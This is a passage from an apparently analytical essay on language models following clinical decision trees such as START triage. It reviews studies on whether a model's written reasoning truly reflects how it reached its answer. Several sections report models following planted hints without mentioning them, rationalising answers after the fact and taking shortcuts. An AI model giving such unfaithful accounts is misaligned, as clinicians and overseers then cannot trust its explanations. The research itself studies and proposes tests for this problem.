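The system missed no referrals and its referral scores are high, but high scores were easy to get on this test. All 99 patients with back pain count as referrals, so a program that always answered "refer" would also score 1.00. On the headache set, the same program would score 0.87, barely less than the system's 0.90. The published precision implies that the system referred 21 or 22 of the 30 headache patients who needed no referral. Only the prostate set gives some evidence that the system can tell which patients need a referral, and it has just five patients who don't.

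"Referral" also seems to mean any action. In each set, the number of non-referrals equals the number of vignettes that meet none of the criteria, and the back-pain actions include simple painkillers. A run could therefore contain a "yes" at the wrong node, end in the wrong action and still count as a correct referral. This largely explains how perfect referral scores can coexist with a pathway score of 0.44.

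### Denials, time windows and counted criteria

The researchers trace many of the headache errors to negation. The system often referred patients whose vignettes contained phrases such as "denies neurological deficits". In one sample, a 55-year-old woman at a routine examination denies unexplained neurological signs and any new headaches. Her note contains the key terms of two nodes, but the right answer to both is no. For headache patients who met none of the criteria, the pathway score was only 0.06. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the average weights every action equally, including those the system chose by mistake.

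Negation caused less trouble in the prostate guideline, where many questions concern a number, such as whether the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a protein that doctors measure in the blood) is at least 20 micrograms per litre. The answer to such a question doesn't depend on how a doctor phrases a denial. The system was right about all five patients who met no criterion, but five is far too few to establish much. Borderline PSA values combined with age-based risk factors were harder.

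In the back-pain guideline, the main difficulty was time. Two of its criteria are "pain onset within 12 weeks – first episode" and "pain onset within 12 weeks – not improving after 1–6 weeks". To tell them apart, a model has to work out when the pain began, whether it has happened before and whether it has improved. One sample patient is ten weeks into a first episode of pain. The vignette doesn't mention whether the pain has improved, so a reader could reasonably put him under either criterion. The choice doesn't matter in his case, because he also has widespread neurological signs, which take priority. But some errors blamed on the model's handling of time may come from vignettes that, like his, fit two nodes.

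Some nodes require a count. For migraine without aura, at least two of three features must be present: nausea, sensitivity to light, and attacks that interfere with activities. The program asks about each feature separately and does the counting, so the model can't miscount during a run. It can still misread a feature, which matters more for a patient with exactly two features than for one with all three. If the model reads each feature correctly 95% of the time, a patient with exactly two passes 91% of the time, while a patient with all three passes 99% of the time because one misreading still leaves two.

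The counting errors the researchers found came earlier, when the language model built the tree. It sometimes wrote the wrong number of required criteria or put loosely related criteria in the same node. The researchers checked every tree by hand and corrected these mistakes before the test.

They also varied the length of the back-pain vignettes and concluded that longer ones introduce noise, but the scores hardly support this. The scores were 0.84 on short vignettes, 0.76 on medium-length ones, and 0.82 on those of at least 200 words.

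### Why the runs ended early

In *CPGPrompt*, the program chose every next node, so a run could not skip ahead. In a tree where every "yes" ends the run, the obvious way for a run to finish before the reference path is for the model to answer "yes" at a node where the reference answer is "no".

Even a low rate of false "yes" answers ends many runs early when the path is long. Suppose the right action belongs to the tenth question, and the model has a 5% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of the nine before it. Only 63% of runs would reach the tenth question. A missed "yes" makes the run continue past the node where it should have ended. Overall, the observed runs were shorter than their reference paths, which suggests that false "yes" answers were more common than missed ones.

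The paper attributes the early endings to the urgency of the first criteria. But in the design it describes, the model answers isolated questions, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache, while the program tracks their order. A tendency to answer "yes" when in doubt would produce the same early endings, even in a tree that began with the mildest conditions.

The published data don't show how many of the early answers were false. The paper reports differences in path length and describes typical errors, but it doesn't count wrong answers by node. A language model wrote the vignettes, and clinicians reviewed only 30 of the 323, so some patients may have met an earlier criterion by accident. In those cases, the error would be in the reference path rather than the run. The system logs every question and answer, so a clinician could check by reading the vignettes behind a sample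 of early "yes" answers.

### What the program guarantees

An outer program always follows the tree's arrows and asks the questions in the prescribed order. The outcome is *T*(*x*′), where *x*′ is the patient's findings as the model read them. This is guaranteed to equal the correct outcome, *T*(*x*), if the model answered every question on the path correctly.

When software computes the outcome from the model's logged answers, the outcome depends on those answers, which a narrated path doesn't guarantee. But the log doesn't show what each answer was based on. The model usually sees the whole case description at every node, so it may choose answers that lead to the outcome it already predicts.

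Patient A, who is walking but breathing fast, shows how this could happen. A model asked "Can the casualty walk?" may recognise START from its training and judge that he is too ill for a green tag. It could then answer "no", perhaps on the grounds that he shouldn't be walking. The next two answers, that he is breathing and that his rate is over 30, are true and lead to red. In the log, every branch would follow correctly from the answers, and the one wrong answer would look like a misreading even though it came from the model's judgement about the outcome.

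Showing the model only the sentence relevant to the question would reduce this risk, but something has to pick out that sentence first. Lu and colleagues' MedDEx has the model extract all the findings before software runs the rules. This gives the model fewer opportunities to steer the result, though it still reads the whole vignette. The wording of the nodes may also help. The conversion prompt in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* requires every node to test something observable, such as a symptom or a laboratory value, and forbids nodes that ask whether a clinical conclusion holds. "Is the breathing rate 30 or more?" leaves less room for the model's overall impression of the patient to affect its answer than "Is the patient in danger?" does.

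### The whole tree or one node at a time

Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) at Sword Health, a company that provides digital programmes for pain, compared the two designs directly in *Arbor*. They used 20 written triage conversations between clinicians and patients, with 174 turns. Annotators marked where in the tree each turn began and where it should lead. The tree has 449 nodes and takes up about 120,000 tokens, the pieces of text a model processes.

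In the single-prompt version, the model received the whole tree as JSON, along with the conversation so far. In one reply, it had to work out its position, choose the next node and write a message to the patient. In the Arbor version, a program gave the model the current node and its outgoing branches. The model wrote out its reasoning, then chose a branch or stayed at the current node, and the program repeated this until the model chose to stay. A separate call produced the message to the patient. The table shows the share of turns that ended at the correct node, averaged over five runs.

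| Model | Whole tree | One node at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 80.6% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 62.8% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.2% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.3% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38.3% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 14.9% | 66.7% |

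Every model did better when given one node at a time, and the average score rose from 58.8% to 88.2%. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 20 points when it had the whole tree but made no real difference when it had one node. This fits the idea that much of the reasoning went into keeping track of the tree. The average cost per turn fell from about 17 cents to about 1 cent, mainly because the model no longer had to process the whole tree on every turn.

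Arbor's architecture changed several things at once, though Silva and colleagues write that the comparison isolates its effect. Arbor started each turn from a known node, while the single prompt required the model to work out its position from the conversation and produce the message in the same reply. A fairer comparison would give both versions the current node. This would probably shrink the gap, though it's hard to guess by how much.

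The scores are also per turn, and the conversations averaged nearly nine turns. If errors were independent, a system that is right on 91% of turns would complete an average conversation without error only about 44% of the time. Some of these errors are mild, because asking for clarification counts as an error whenever the annotated path moves on. This scoring rule may also be why so many different models score about 91%.

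A wrong move is more serious because Arbor moves only forward, unless the tree contains a branch back, and can't detect that it has taken a wrong branch. With the single prompt, the model works out its position again at every turn, so it could in principle recover from an earlier mistake. A test that scores each turn separately doesn't measure this advantage.

The benefit of an outer program probably depends on the size of the tree as well as the strength of the model. With Oniani and colleagues' eight-leaf COVID-19 tree, an outer program gave GPT-4 hardly any advantage over a single long prompt, and START is even smaller. For a strong model and a six-question tree, an outer program may add little accuracy, so the main reasons to use one are that it guarantees the moves and keeps a log.

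### Turning a guideline into a tree

Someone has to build the outer program's tree from the guideline. A mistake at this stage is worse than a single reading error, because it affects every patient who reaches the faulty node. It won't show up in the log either, because the model and the program are both following the tree.

*MEDDM* lists three common obstacles to converting flowcharts into trees. Some flowcharts draw "yes" and "no" as separate boxes, so software wrongly treats them as nodes. Some contain loops, such as a repeated assessment, and a program could repeat them forever. Several arrows can also lead to the same box, which can't happen in a tree. The conversion turned the answer boxes back into labels, replaced each loop with a copy of the earlier node, and duplicated shared boxes. Graduate students then checked the results by hand.

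Guidelines written in prose leave more to interpretation. The model used in *CPGPrompt* was less precise when converting time and sequence than when converting clinical conditions, so a requirement such as "symptoms lasting more than six weeks" could be misplaced in the logic. Long guidelines are also harder to convert, because the system converts them in segments and then joins the pieces.

The required output format can cause errors too. The conversion prompt in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) calls for nested JSON in which every leaf contains at least one treatment. Guidelines often don't specify what to do for patients who don't meet a criterion. The model must then leave that branch out or fill its leaf with a treatment the guideline doesn't recommend.

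Software can catch some of these mistakes. Before it uses a tree, Arbor checks for nodes that no path reaches, branches that lead to nodes that don't exist, and loops without an exit. But these checks cover only the tree's shape. If someone swapped YELLOW and RED at START's last question, the tree would pass every check and send every casualty who obeys commands at that point to red. Comparing the nodes with the guideline would expose the swap, and so would running a few patients with known outcomes through the tree. The conversion prompt in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* makes the comparison easier by asking for the supporting text behind each node.

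Shen and colleagues instead train the guideline logic into the model itself. They ran MedGuideX's guidelines, converted into small programs, on invented patients to generate questions with known answers. Some questions change one fact about a patient and ask for the new outcome. Across four tests of clinical reasoning, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8%, up from 53.3% before this training. A version of CPGPrompt adapted to the same tests lowered the average to 40.2%, but it had to build its trees from whatever recommendations a search retrieved, so this is hardly a fair test of following a tree known to apply. MedGuideX's training has two weaknesses in teaching a model to follow the right path. Its final stage rewards only the correct answer, however the model reached it. The researchers also discarded every changed case in which the outcome stayed the same, so the training questions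 about changed facts include no patients like B, who stays red when his breathing rate returns to normal.

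## Whether the narrated path is the path followed

Training that rewards only correct answers lets a model reach them by any route. Researchers can test whether the written steps describe that route by changing the case or the steps and checking what happens to the answer. They have run many such experiments on general knowledge, arithmetic and computer code, and a few on medical exam questions. No experiment seems to have tested a model narrating its way through START or another clinical tree in its prompt, so the conclusions below about START are mostly inferred from other tasks.

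### Faithful, convincing and correct

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the answer was produced, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about how the program works, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

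Patient C, the yellow casualty from the previous section, cannot walk, breathes 26 times a minute, has a normal pulse and obeys commands. Suppose a model tags her yellow because her description sounds fairly mild, and then writes five correct lines from N1 to N6. The narration is convincing and has full path agreement, but it isn't faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out tests based on human-supplied correct answers, because these describe what the model should have done rather than what it did. A reference path is a correct answer of this kind, so no measure of path agreement can also measure faithfulness.

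They are equally wary of methods that are supposed to be transparent by design. A template with one line per node is such a method, so its transparency has to be tested.

Finally, they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any short explanation leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. It is more useful to know how faithful a model's narrations are for a given task or kind of patient. With START, the narrations might be reliable for patient C but unreliable for someone like patient A, who is tagged green but looks much sicker.

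### Why writing the steps first isn't enough

The usual case for trusting a narration goes like this:

1. The model writes the steps before the answer.
2. Every word it writes depends on the words before it.
3. So the steps produced the answer.

Whether the first premise holds depends mostly on prompt design. It fails when the model gives the answer first, as in GPT-4.1's explanation of the Ewing sarcoma case, and it can fail less visibly when a model has already worked out the answer in separate reasoning.

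The second premise is true, but it shows only that the steps can influence the colour, not that they do. "The words before it" also include the whole prompt, so the model can work out patient C's colour from the tree and the phrase "26 times a minute" without using the five lines it wrote.

The argument is stronger when it rests on difficulty. If a model can solve a problem only by writing, the text must contribute to the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes written reasoning that forms part of the computation from reasoning that justifies the result afterwards, and hard problems push a model towards the first kind. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long a procedure must be before its length makes it hard. It tested models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, and every model became less accurate as the number of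 steps grew.

Patient C's path is relatively easy. It has five nodes, each a yes-or-no question whose answer is nearly explicit in the description, and there is no running total to remember. A strong model of 2026 can probably get from the description to the colour without writing anything, in which case the argument from difficulty gives little reason to think that the lines matter. A simple test would be to give the model the same tree and patients, with any separate reasoning turned off, and ask for only the colour. If it is as accurate as with the full template, it doesn't need the lines, though it may still use them when they are there. The argument is stronger for Arbor's much larger tree, where more reasoning helped GPT-5.

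A model could run all five of START's tests internally, choose yellow, and then write five lines that describe those tests accurately. The lines would match the path the model followed but would not have affected the colour. Some researchers would call this narration unfaithful because they require the answer to depend causally on the text, but an accurate description is arguably enough for someone auditing a triage decision. The experiments below therefore measure both whether the answer depends on the *findings* that the narration cites and whether it depends on the *written lines*.

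Here is what each experiment would look like for patient C.

| Experiment | Result that supports the narration | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change her breathing rate from 26 to 34 | Red, with the path ending at N4 | Still yellow |
| Replace the N4 line with "YES, RED" and let the model continue | Red, or an open correction of the line | Yellow, with no comment on the line |
| Stop after N2 and demand a colour | The colour becomes less reliable | Yellow, as reliably as before |
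| Add "a senior paramedic has tagged her red" | Yellow, or red with the remark mentioned | Red, with no mention of the remark |
| Look for the colour in the network before N1 | Not there yet | Already there |

### Changing a finding in the case

If patient C's breathing rate rises to 34 and her tag stays yellow, the breathing rate didn't affect the answer, whatever is written on the N4 line. If the tag becomes red, the answer depends on the breathing rate, or at least on something that changed with it. That doesn't show that the model checked the rate third or used the threshold of 30. Testing rates of 29 and 30 would help check the threshold.

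Patient C suits this experiment because changing any finding on her path changes her tag. She would be green if she could walk, and red if she had any of fast breathing, no pulse or a failure to obey commands. A tester should also change something START ignores, such as adding chest pain, and check that the tag stays yellow. Each version needs several runs because the tag can change by chance.

The experiments on medical questions mostly delete findings instead of changing them. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of American medical licensing exams. The models had to give up to five reasoning steps, each with a word-for-word quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out the quoted passages in the question one at a time and asked again. Only about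 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

They take this as a sign that the stated steps often don't determine the answer. They may be right, but exam questions are full of overlapping clues. Their sample case is a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and a distinctive blood smear, all of which point to the same rare syndrome. Someone who had used all four clues would still give the same answer if one were removed. Patient B poses the same problem because he has three separate reasons for a red tag.

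In the paper's own results, each model's accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points after the deletions. This contradicts the paper's claim that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them. The claim is based on comparing the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers, compared with 86 to 92 right ones.

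Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did a similar experiment with six smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and the medical model MedGemma, on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer. Removing mentions of a concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones, and also lower for questions that a model answered consistently. Bolla and colleagues conclude that correct and consistent answers often come from shortcuts, which the model then explains in plausible clinical language.

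Random variation in the answers could also explain this result. When the researchers asked the same question ten times with nothing removed, on average roughly 12% of the answers differed from the rest. Their score counts any change after they delete a concept as evidence that the concept mattered, without subtracting this variation. Low-confidence answers will change more often, and they are also the most likely to be inconsistent and wrong. In the paper's worked example, two of the three concepts that count as causal are DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Both are the model's conclusions and neither appears in the case summary, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

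*TRIAGE* (2026) has the control that these two experiments lack. It describes a system that predicts patients' risk from hospital measurements and explains each prediction in prose. Despite its name, it doesn't use START. For 1,000 patients, the researchers erased the measurements that the explanation cited and, separately, the same number of randomly chosen ones. Random erasure barely affected the predictions, while erasing the cited measurements moved them further and further from the originals. Most sentences whose evidence had been erased also disappeared from the new explanations. This is good evidence that the predictions depended on the cited measurements, so medical explanations don't always fail such tests.

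Even when a model clearly passes, a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the original explanation was faithful, as Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*. Deleting the pulse from patient C's description might change her colour because the missing information makes the model cautious. Jiang and colleagues reviewed the field up to October 2026 and found only one clinical study of this type, by Afolabi and colleagues. They missed Bolla and colleagues' preprint, but two small studies of exam questions are still very little evidence.

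A tester can also leave the patient alone and change the tree, which shows whether the answer depends on the supplied text.

### Editing and cutting the written steps

The experiments above can't show whether the written steps affect the answer, because the model writes new ones each time. The alternative is to change the steps themselves. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) states that if a model depends on its intermediate steps, changing a step that should affect the solution should change the answer in a predictable way.

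Lanham and colleagues first did this on a large scale in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They truncated and reworded chains of thought, and inserted mistakes into them. According to the summary in Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models could reach correct answers even when their stated reasoning had been disrupted. The models they tested are long out of date, but most later experiments use the same methods.

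*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to a decision tree. It uses four tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into the answer. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, and the marks add up to a score. In another, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gives a verdict. In a third, it traces a short computer program line by line and states the output. The researchers edited the structure, such as by changing a true to a false, and had the model give its final answer again. The rule determines what the new answer should be.

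The table shows how often a model's answer followed from its own structure, and how often it did so both before and after the edit.

| Model | Chemistry grading | Fact-checking | Program tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70%, then 64% | 81%, then 59% | 60%, then 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85%, then 75% | 85%, then 50% | 66%, then 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83%, then 70% | 45%, then 10% | 74%, then 16% |

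Across all 12 models, the average drop was around 20 points on each of these tasks. It was smaller on the fourth task, checking statements against tables, but there the answers often didn't follow from the structure in the first place. The models were fairly consistent with what they had written until someone edited it, after which they often gave the answer that the original input supported.

The drop depended on whether the model could manage without the structure. In fact-checking, models averaged 82% accuracy with no written structure, and most of them often ignored the edits. In chemistry grading, they averaged only 27% without it, and the stronger models followed most of the edits. The clearest evidence comes from program tracing, where the largest Qwen models did worst, apparently because they could run the program themselves and didn't need the trace.

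In START, the colour follows from a supplied rule, as in chemistry grading, but a capable model can also get it directly from the description, as in program tracing. If the pattern holds, stronger models would be more likely to ignore an edited N4 line, and a flawless narration would be weaker evidence that the model followed the narrated path if it came from a strong model than from one that struggles.

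A model can be right to ignore an edit. If the N4 line reads "26 times a minute, YES, RED", a model that answers yellow has tagged patient C correctly, but it does so without mentioning the line, which leaves a record that contradicts the tag. Somov and colleagues' standard prompt also didn't warn the models that the structure might change. Adding a warning and an instruction to give the structure priority helped in some cases and hurt in others. For Qwen3 8B, the share of answers that followed the structure both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading, but the most forceful wording lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking.

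Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error into a correct structure than an edit that fixed an incorrect one. A clinician who corrects a misread finding may therefore not see the tag change as expected. However, the two kinds of edit apply to different cases, and the cases a model got wrong at first may just be harder.

When the researchers had the model pass its structure to a program that computed the answer, the drop shrank to less than 3 points in most cases. This supports using the outer programs described in the previous section. It is weaker evidence about narrations, because the model no longer has to derive anything from what it wrote.

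A model may follow an edited line because it defers to whoever seems to have inserted it, rather than because it relies on that step. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which tests medical models that read images, argues that earlier experiments confuse the two. With patient C, a tester could put the same false claim about her breathing in a colleague's remark outside the narration. If the model classifies her as red just as often after the remark as after the edited line, the edited-line experiment has measured suggestibility.

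Cutting the narration short avoids this problem because nothing false is inserted. After N2, patient C's lines establish only that she cannot walk and is breathing, so she could still be red or yellow. If the model classifies such patients as accurately as it does with all five lines, it didn't need the rest. The test set should contain equal numbers of red and yellow casualties, because most combinations of the remaining findings lead to red, and a model that always answered red would otherwise score well. A model that answers correctly without the missing lines may still have checked the breathing rate, pulse and response to commands internally, so this result is stronger evidence that the lines were unnecessary than that they were inaccurate.

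When the steps are actions in software, researchers can compare the answer with a log of what the model did. *One Step at a Time* (2026) gave models standard operating procedures from a range of business settings and recorded which tools they used. In 2.1% to 4.5% of all trials, the models gave correct answers without running the prescribed tools. In the "know your business" setting, this was true of 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers. When a model answers START's questions by reading a description, there is no such log to check.

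### Planting a hint

Another approach is to add something to the prompt that should be irrelevant, then check whether it changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that features such as the position of the correct option in the worked examples could steer a model's answer while its explanation gave other reasons.

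In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models whose reasoning is separate from their answers. They put misleading hints in questions and checked whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged using them. The models often didn't, and Young cites acknowledgement rates as low as 25%, without breaking them down by model.

On medical questions, Afolabi and colleagues found that the effect of position had almost disappeared. When the correct option in the examples was always B, the three models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. When the prompt contained an explicit but wrong hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it 85% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and GPT-5 74%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, and the other two models' almost never did. The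 researchers concede that models trained to follow instructions will tend to comply with such a direct statement, which makes following the hint easier to excuse than failing to mention it.

The strict START template has no field for remarks. If the prompt for patient C includes the senior paramedic's remark, a model can reach red only by misstating a finding, taking a wrong branch or contradicting its last line. A comparison with the reference path would catch any of these errors, though the narration wouldn't reveal their cause. If the paramedic had tagged patient B red instead, the remark would agree with the tree, and neither the narration nor the comparison would show its influence.

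Resisting or mentioning one hint shows only how the model handles that hint. It doesn't show that the rest of the narration is faithful.

### Unfaithful steps without a hint

Because critics can object that planted hints are artificial, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one place is south of another and the same question with the places swapped. One answer in each pair must be yes and the other no. They gave 4,834 pairs to 15 leading models and one model without further training, and collected ten responses to each question.

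A pair counted as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or towards no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly that a river in India can't be south of a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it often answered no again, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable alone, and the inconsistency shows only when the two are compared. The researchers acknowledge that a change in wording could also change which facts a model recalls, but they think the pattern is too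 systematic for that to be the full explanation.

The method can also be applied to a decision tree. A tester could ask at N4 whether the breathing rate is 30 or more, then ask in a separate run whether it is under 30 and swap the branches. The findings are in the prompt, so the answers should depend less on recall. The low rates for the stronger models are encouraging, but they cover only this kind of inconsistency. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changes details of ordinary prompts and finds further cases, including some in which the reasoning contains no false claim but omits something that affected the answer.

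### Looking for the decision before the first line

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for its answer before the narration begins. One way is with a probe, a simple formula used to predict the answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) builds a probe for yes-or-no questions by averaging the activations at the last point before the reasoning, separately for questions the model goes on to answer yes and no. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point in that direction.

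*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call a software tool. The probes were right more than 90% of the time before the model had written any reasoning, with both models on both benchmarks. The researchers then pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call, which affected both the reasoning and the decision. This second step matters because a probe alone can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

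By contrast, in *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can choose not to act, the decision formed late in the reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also gives a reason to distrust some probes. In its main experiments, the probe predicted the final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. A probe may therefore be detecting the next word instead of a settled decision. The paper reports one setting where this wasn't so.

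A probe for START is also hard to interpret because the patient description already contains everything that determines the colour. A probe that predicts "red" before N1 might only be detecting the words "no radial pulse". To rule this out, a researcher could train the probe on patients who are red because of their breathing and test it on patients who are red because they don't obey commands. A probe that passes this test might still be detecting a general impression of severity, so the test should also include people like patient A, who seem very ill but are green.

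If the probe passes all of these checks and detects the colour before the model writes its first line, the model may have guessed from an overall impression, or it may have run START's tests without writing them out and then described them. Changing the findings one at a time would help to distinguish these explanations. Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that had examined activations in this way.

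### When the reasoning and the final steps disagree

Young compared the separate reasoning with the final answer for 12 open-weight models, whose reasoning anyone can read in full. He asked the models 498 general-knowledge and science questions with misleading hints and selected the 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer.

| Where the response mentioned the hint | Share |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
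| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases that mentioned the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Someone who read only the answers would have missed most mentions of the hints.

Young's exact figures depend on a crude keyword search. Words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" can occur for other reasons, and the reasoning has more chances to contain them because it is usually far longer than the answer. Some of the responses would also have been wrong without a hint. But mentions only in the answer were so rare that the imbalance is probably real. *Lie to Me* (2026), a related paper, cites earlier work suggesting that separate reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output.

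Different kinds of mismatch between a model's reasoning and its narrated path through a decision tree mean different things. If the reasoning covers patient C's pulse and response to commands but the narration omits them, the model may just have shortened its account, as the "thinking" Qwen3 models may have done in MEGA-CDP.

A more serious mismatch occurs if the reasoning about patient B reads "no pulse, so red" and the narration then gives the reference path, which ends at his breathing rate and never reaches the pulse. The narration has full path agreement, but the model appears to have composed it afterwards to fit the template.

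The reasoning isn't necessarily the true account either, because the model generated that text too. Changing the case can help decide between the two. If patient B has a normal pulse and obeys commands, but his breathing rate is still 34, the tree still makes him red at N4. If the model now tags him yellow, his breathing rate wasn't enough to produce the original red tag, and the narration that ended at N4 was wrong about why he got it.

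## Shortcuts to the answer

Patient B's red tag would still have a sound basis if it depended on his missing pulse instead of his breathing rate, because either finding is enough for red in a casualty who is breathing but cannot walk. Relying on how ill he sounds would be a shortcut, because the tag would then be right only by luck.

### When it is safe to leave out a question

A model takes a shortcut when the information its answer depends on does not settle the tree's outcome for the patient. Suppose the answer for patient *x* depends only on a set of findings *S*, and let *T*(*x*) be the tree's outcome for *x*. The model has taken a shortcut if some other possible patient *x*′ has the same findings in *S* but *T*(*x*′) differs from *T*(*x*). If no such patient exists, *S* settles the outcome, and the model has left out only questions that could not have changed it, which is legitimate.

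Most decision trees allow some tests to be skipped without changing the outcome. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a path can contain arbitrarily more tests than are needed to settle the outcome. They found unnecessary tests in almost every kind of tree they examined, including textbook examples. Their trees come from machine learning, but the same logic applies to START.

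*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) analyses a tiny case, a tree that sorts drawings into crosses and circles. If *y* is above 0.73, the drawing gets one label. If not, it gets that same label when *x* is above 0.64 and the other label when it isn't. For a drawing with *x* above 0.64, the test on *y* makes no difference. (The paper's text has *x* and *y* the other way round here, which contradicts its verdicts on the other paths.)

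Patient D cannot walk, breathes 20 times a minute, has a normal pulse and does not obey commands. His reference path has five questions and ends in red, but three findings are enough to determine that result: he cannot walk, he is breathing and he does not obey commands. A model can leave out his breathing rate and pulse and still reach red, because a bad result on either would also have made him red.

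Patient C has the same findings except that she breathes 26 times a minute and obeys commands, so she is yellow. Leaving out her breathing rate is a shortcut, because an otherwise identical patient who breathes 34 times a minute is red. The same omission is harmless for D but unsafe for C, and a model has to check whether the patient obeys commands to determine which case applies.

The definition also provides a test for shortcuts. A model that uses only *S* gives *x* and *x*′ the same answer, so it must get at least one of them wrong. Testing the model on both can therefore expose a shortcut that testing it on one might miss.

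### Five shortcuts and how to expose them

*S* can include anything in the prompt, such as a remark that gives away the answer. The table lists five shortcuts a model might take with START, the trace each could leave in the narration, and a pair of cases that would expose each shortcut.

| Shortcut | Possible trace | Pair of cases | Correct tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging overall severity | The casualty "can walk" but is red, or the narration cites chest pain | Patient A, and the same man unable to walk | Green, red |
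| Matching a familiar diagnosis | A diagnosis that no node requires, or no mention of the decisive detail | Two casualties with a history of panic attacks, too frightened to stand, breathing 24 and 36 times a minute | Yellow, red |
| Choosing the leaf first | A misread finding that happens to support the tag, or nothing | Patient C, and a version whose last sentence says she does not obey commands | Yellow, red |
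| Copying a leaked answer | A quotation of the leak, or nothing | Patient C "waiting with the other yellow casualties", breathing 26 and 34 times a minute | Yellow, red |
| Recalling the guideline | A threshold that is not in the supplied tree, or nothing | One casualty breathing exactly 30 times a minute, with "30 or more" and then "over 30" in the tree | Red, yellow |

Except for patient A, the casualties have normal findings wherever the table lists none. The last pair changes the tree but keeps the same patient, because a model that recalls the guideline may assess every patient correctly.

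The traces are less reliable than the pairs because a model that reached yellow for patient C by any of the shortcuts can still write five correct lines. It is also easy to leak the answer by accident, as in the *MedGUIDE* vignette that mentions the planned drug before asking for the next treatment.

### Near-identical patients with different diagnoses

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) is the largest test with pairs of this kind. It is named after the Einstellung effect, a psychological term for sticking to a familiar solution when the problem has changed.

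The researchers built 5,383 pairs in four stages:

1. They started from a public dataset of 226,814 patients with 49 diseases, and kept those for whom the correct diagnosis and its closest rival had almost equal probabilities.
2. A language model turned each patient's data into a first-person description.
3. A language model found the phrase that most favoured the correct diagnosis and replaced it with one that favoured the rival.
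4. Three other models judged the result, and at least two had to agree that it now supported the rival.

In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. A relative has had a collapsed lung. In the original version, the patient has also had a collapsed lung, and the correct diagnosis is another one. In the altered version, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, so the correct diagnosis is a clot in the lung. The model in the paper's example diagnosed a collapsed lung in both versions.

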